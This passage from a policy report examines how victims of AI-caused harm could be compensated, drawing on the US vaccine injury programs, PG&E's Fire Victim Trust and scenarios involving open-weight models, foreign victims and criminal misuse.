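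- **Loss threshold:** One cause killed or seriously injured more than 50 people within 12 months, or did more than $1 billion of damage. The total would include uninsured losses, because otherwise AI exclusions could keep it below the threshold.
- **Certifying authority:** An independent board with the power to demand developers' records would publish a preliminary decision within 60 days and a final one within a year, with reasons that a court could review. If the board missed the first deadline, victims would receive a small advance anyway.

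The threshold adds up all harm from one cause, so wrong doses at thousands of clinics would qualify together, whereas they would not under California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The weakest part of this draft is the "materially contributed" test. Once most companies use AI, someone could blame it for part of almost any large accident. If AI software scheduled the deliveries at a warehouse that burned down, the board would have to decide whether the fire would have been much smaller without the software. A stricter test would keep claims from ordinary accidents out of the fund but would also exclude some people AI had harmed.

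Developers might also withhold information if they expected victims' lawyers to use the board's findings. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the probable cause of a crash in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would encourage developers to cooperate, but victims whose losses exceeded the fund's payments would have to gather more of their own evidence before suing.

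### Two ways to compensate vaccine injuries

The United States has two programs that compensate people injured by vaccines. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) covers routine vaccines, and manufacturers pay a tax on each dose to fund it. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) covers vaccines, drugs and devices that the government designates for emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines. Congress funds it through appropriations.

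The CICP figures for 2026 come from *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), by HRSA, the federal health agency that runs the program.

| | VICP | CICP |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | Appropriations from Congress |
| Claims filed | About 28,000 by early 2025 | 14,760 by June 2026 |
| Decided claims found eligible | Nearly half | 1.9% |
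| Money paid | About $5 billion | Several million dollars by 2024 |
| Time | Commonly two to three years | 46% of all claims still undecided in June 2026 |
| Usual deadline to claim | Three years after the first symptom | One year after receiving the product |
| Lawyers' fees | The program usually pays them, even for reasonable claims that fail | The claimant pays |

Only 90 people had received money from the CICP by June 2026. Some awards were tiny because the program pays only what other sources, such as health insurance, do not. HRSA (2025) lists awards of $182.20 for a shoulder injury and $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

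Different sources of money do not explain why the two programs accept such different shares of claims. HRSA had denied 7,855 CICP claims:

- 39% lacked the required medical records;
- 34% missed the deadline;
- 21% did not meet the standard of proof or did not involve a covered injury;
- 5% did not involve a product the program covers.

None of these reasons is a lack of money. Even among the 1,831 claims that were either found eligible or rejected over the proof or the injury, only 8% succeeded. The CICP requires "compelling, reliable, valid" evidence that the product directly caused the injury, unless the injury appears on an official table. The VICP also has a table, but for injuries not on it, a petitioner only has to show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. About 60% of VICP awards come from settlements in which the government does not concede that the vaccine caused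 the injury.

The comparison is imperfect because the programs cover different products and VICP petitioners usually have lawyers, who turn away weak cases. Many of the people the CICP rejected may have had injuries that no vaccine caused. Still, the missed deadlines are the clearest sign that rules can matter more than money, since the VICP would have given most of the people who missed them more time.

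Funding probably has more effect on speed. The CICP received 13,333 COVID-19 claims by mid-2024, compared with 491 claims in its first decade, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024). GAO's *COVID-19* report found that the program had decided 25% of all its claims by June 2024. Two years later, it had decided 54%. At that pace, it would need another three years to clear the backlog. A program that relies on Congress for its staff budget cannot easily expand in an emergency.

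Payments can be slow even when a fund has plenty of money. The trust fund of the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) holds more than $4 billion, but the law allows only eight special masters, the court officials who decide its cases.

An AI fund could adopt a table like the VICP's. After the faulty update, for example, it could presume that the update caused certain billing errors at any business that ran it between two dates. The fund would pay some businesses whose errors had another cause, but it would avoid 10,000 separate investigations. It should also count the filing deadline from when victims could reasonably have learned of AI's role. A patient's family might take two years to find out that a model had chosen the dose, and by then a deadline like the CICP's would have passed.

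### Paying fire victims in the company's own shares

During its bankruptcy, the California utility PG&E promised about 70,000 fire victims $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in PG&E shares. PG&E paid its separate settlements with insurers and local governments entirely in cash. The victims were the only claimants who had to take shares, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *PG&E Fire Victims Will Soon Receive Final Compensation*.

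PG&E set up the Fire Victim Trust in July 2020 to make the payments. The trust did not know how large all the claims would be, so it paid everyone the same percentage of an approved claim and raised the percentage as it learned more and sold its shares:

| Date | Share of each approved claim paid so far |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | 30% |
| February 2022 | 45% |
| January 2023 | 60% |
| April 2024 | 66% |
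| October 2024 | 70% |
| October 2026 | 71.25% |

The Fire Victim Trust made its last payment in October 2026. It had awarded victims $19.57 billion and paid them $13.96 billion, or 71 cents on the dollar (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). Victims of the 2018 Camp Fire waited nearly eight years for the last of that money. Some lawyers had suggested that victims would receive everything they were owed, but Cathy Yanni, the trustee, said this "was never true" because nobody recovers 100% in a bankruptcy.

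The shares caused much of the delay. In mid-2021 they traded at around $10, but the trust needed a price of about $14 to be worth the promised $13.5 billion, according to *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*. The trust waited for the price to recover and sold its last 67.7 million shares in December 2023 for $1.2 billion, or nearly $18 each.

The trust raised more money by waiting to sell its shares. If it had sold all 477 million at $10, it would have had about $11.5 billion, enough to pay 59% of the awards. Because the share price recovered, the final shortfall came mainly from claims that were much larger than the settlement. Even $13.5 billion in cash on the first day would have paid only 69% of the awards.

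But the victims bore the risk that the share price would not recover. In July 2021, while the trust still held all its shares, PG&E's equipment started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. A lower share price after that fire could have reduced the compensation of people who had lost their homes in earlier PG&E fires.

The ranking of claims also affected how much victims received. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had sought about $3.9 billion from the same settlement for its disaster spending. RTO Insider's *PG&E Resolves Dispute with Fire Victims, FEMA* reported that the agency dropped its claim on the trust before PG&E left bankruptcy. If FEMA had shared the money equally with the victims, the victims would have received about 59%.

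Paying victims in an AI developer's shares would be especially risky if the company's value depended on the model that had caused the disaster. BP's compensation trust was safer because BP paid in cash and pledged oil and gas income for the rest. A law on AI reserves could also put victims ahead of government agencies seeking repayment for the emergency response.

### An open-weight model with no solvent developer

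Suppose a university lab publishes a model's weights, and a small company turns the model into a medical chatbot. The chatbot's bad advice harms hundreds of people, who lose $2 billion in total. The lab has no money, and the company has $50 million of insurance. If the victims sue the company and win, they can collect 2.5% of their losses.

A public fund works best when there is no defendant who can pay, because victims would have to show only that AI caused the harm. However, the fund's rules would have to cover models whose developers had never contributed. Britain has a similar arrangement for road accidents. The Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraceable drivers, and all motor insurers pay for it through a levy.

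A developers' pool could pay victims of a non-member's model if the law required it to, though its members would object to paying for a rival they could not inspect. A government could also pay after an incident, but the victims would have no right to the money until it passed a law.

Any payer would still have trouble getting evidence. The developer of a closed model can check its own logs, but an open-weight model runs on the user's computers, and the user may delete the records. A fund could ask hospitals and other large users to keep a record of which model they ran and when.

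### Victims in another country

Suppose an American company's model gives dangerous advice to patients in Thailand. The patients could sue in Thailand, but the developer might have no assets there. If they sued in the United States, the judge could dismiss the case on the ground that a Thai court should hear it.

In 1984, a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people near a plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. An American court sent the victims' claims to India in 1986, and the company settled there in 1989 for $470 million.

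Tran notes that countries also differ in how much compensation they award and how well their courts work, so patients with the same injury could receive very different amounts. If a Thai company had adapted the American model, its responsibility would probably be clearer than the original developer's, but the company might have much less money.

A trust set up by the developer in advance is the best way to get money to victims in different countries, as long as its terms accept claims from any country and do not require a court judgment. An international insurer can also cover harm worldwide, but under an ordinary liability policy it pays only if the developer is liable. An American public fund would probably exclude most foreign victims. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), for example, covers damage abroad only in a few cases, such as attacks on certain aircraft and ships.

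Public money can reach victims in other countries if governments plan for it. During the pandemic, COVAX, the international vaccine program, set up a no-fault compensation scheme for people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious vaccine injuries. Donors financed it through a small charge on each dose. People who accepted payment gave up their right to sue. A similar AI scheme would need rich countries to pay for injuries abroad, which may be harder to arrange while they are competing over the technology.

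### A criminal who used the model

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find weaknesses in hospital computers, then shuts down 400 hospitals. The police might know within days that it was an attack but take months to learn that the group had used AI. The group may have used several models, and each developer could argue that another model or a human hacker had found the weaknesses used in the attack.

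Even with complete records, victims might struggle to show that a developer was liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law is still unclear on whether developers must prevent their models from contributing to harm and whether users share the blame for the instructions they give. Victims could receive nothing from the developer's reserve while courts decided these questions.

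The hospitals' own insurance would pay them fastest if it covered cyberattacks and did not exclude those involving AI or state-backed hackers. It would do little for patients who died because their ambulance had to go to another hospital.

Government money is best suited to the patients' claims, because a government can pay them without waiting to learn who was at fault. After September 11, Congress compensated families without first deciding whether the airlines had been careless. A public fund that pays regardless of fault could pay sooner than Congress did, since it would already have rules and staff. It could then sue any developer whose safeguards had been inadequate, as the oil spill fund seeks repayment from whoever caused a spill. The patients' families would already have their money even if the lawsuit took more than five years, as Merck's did.
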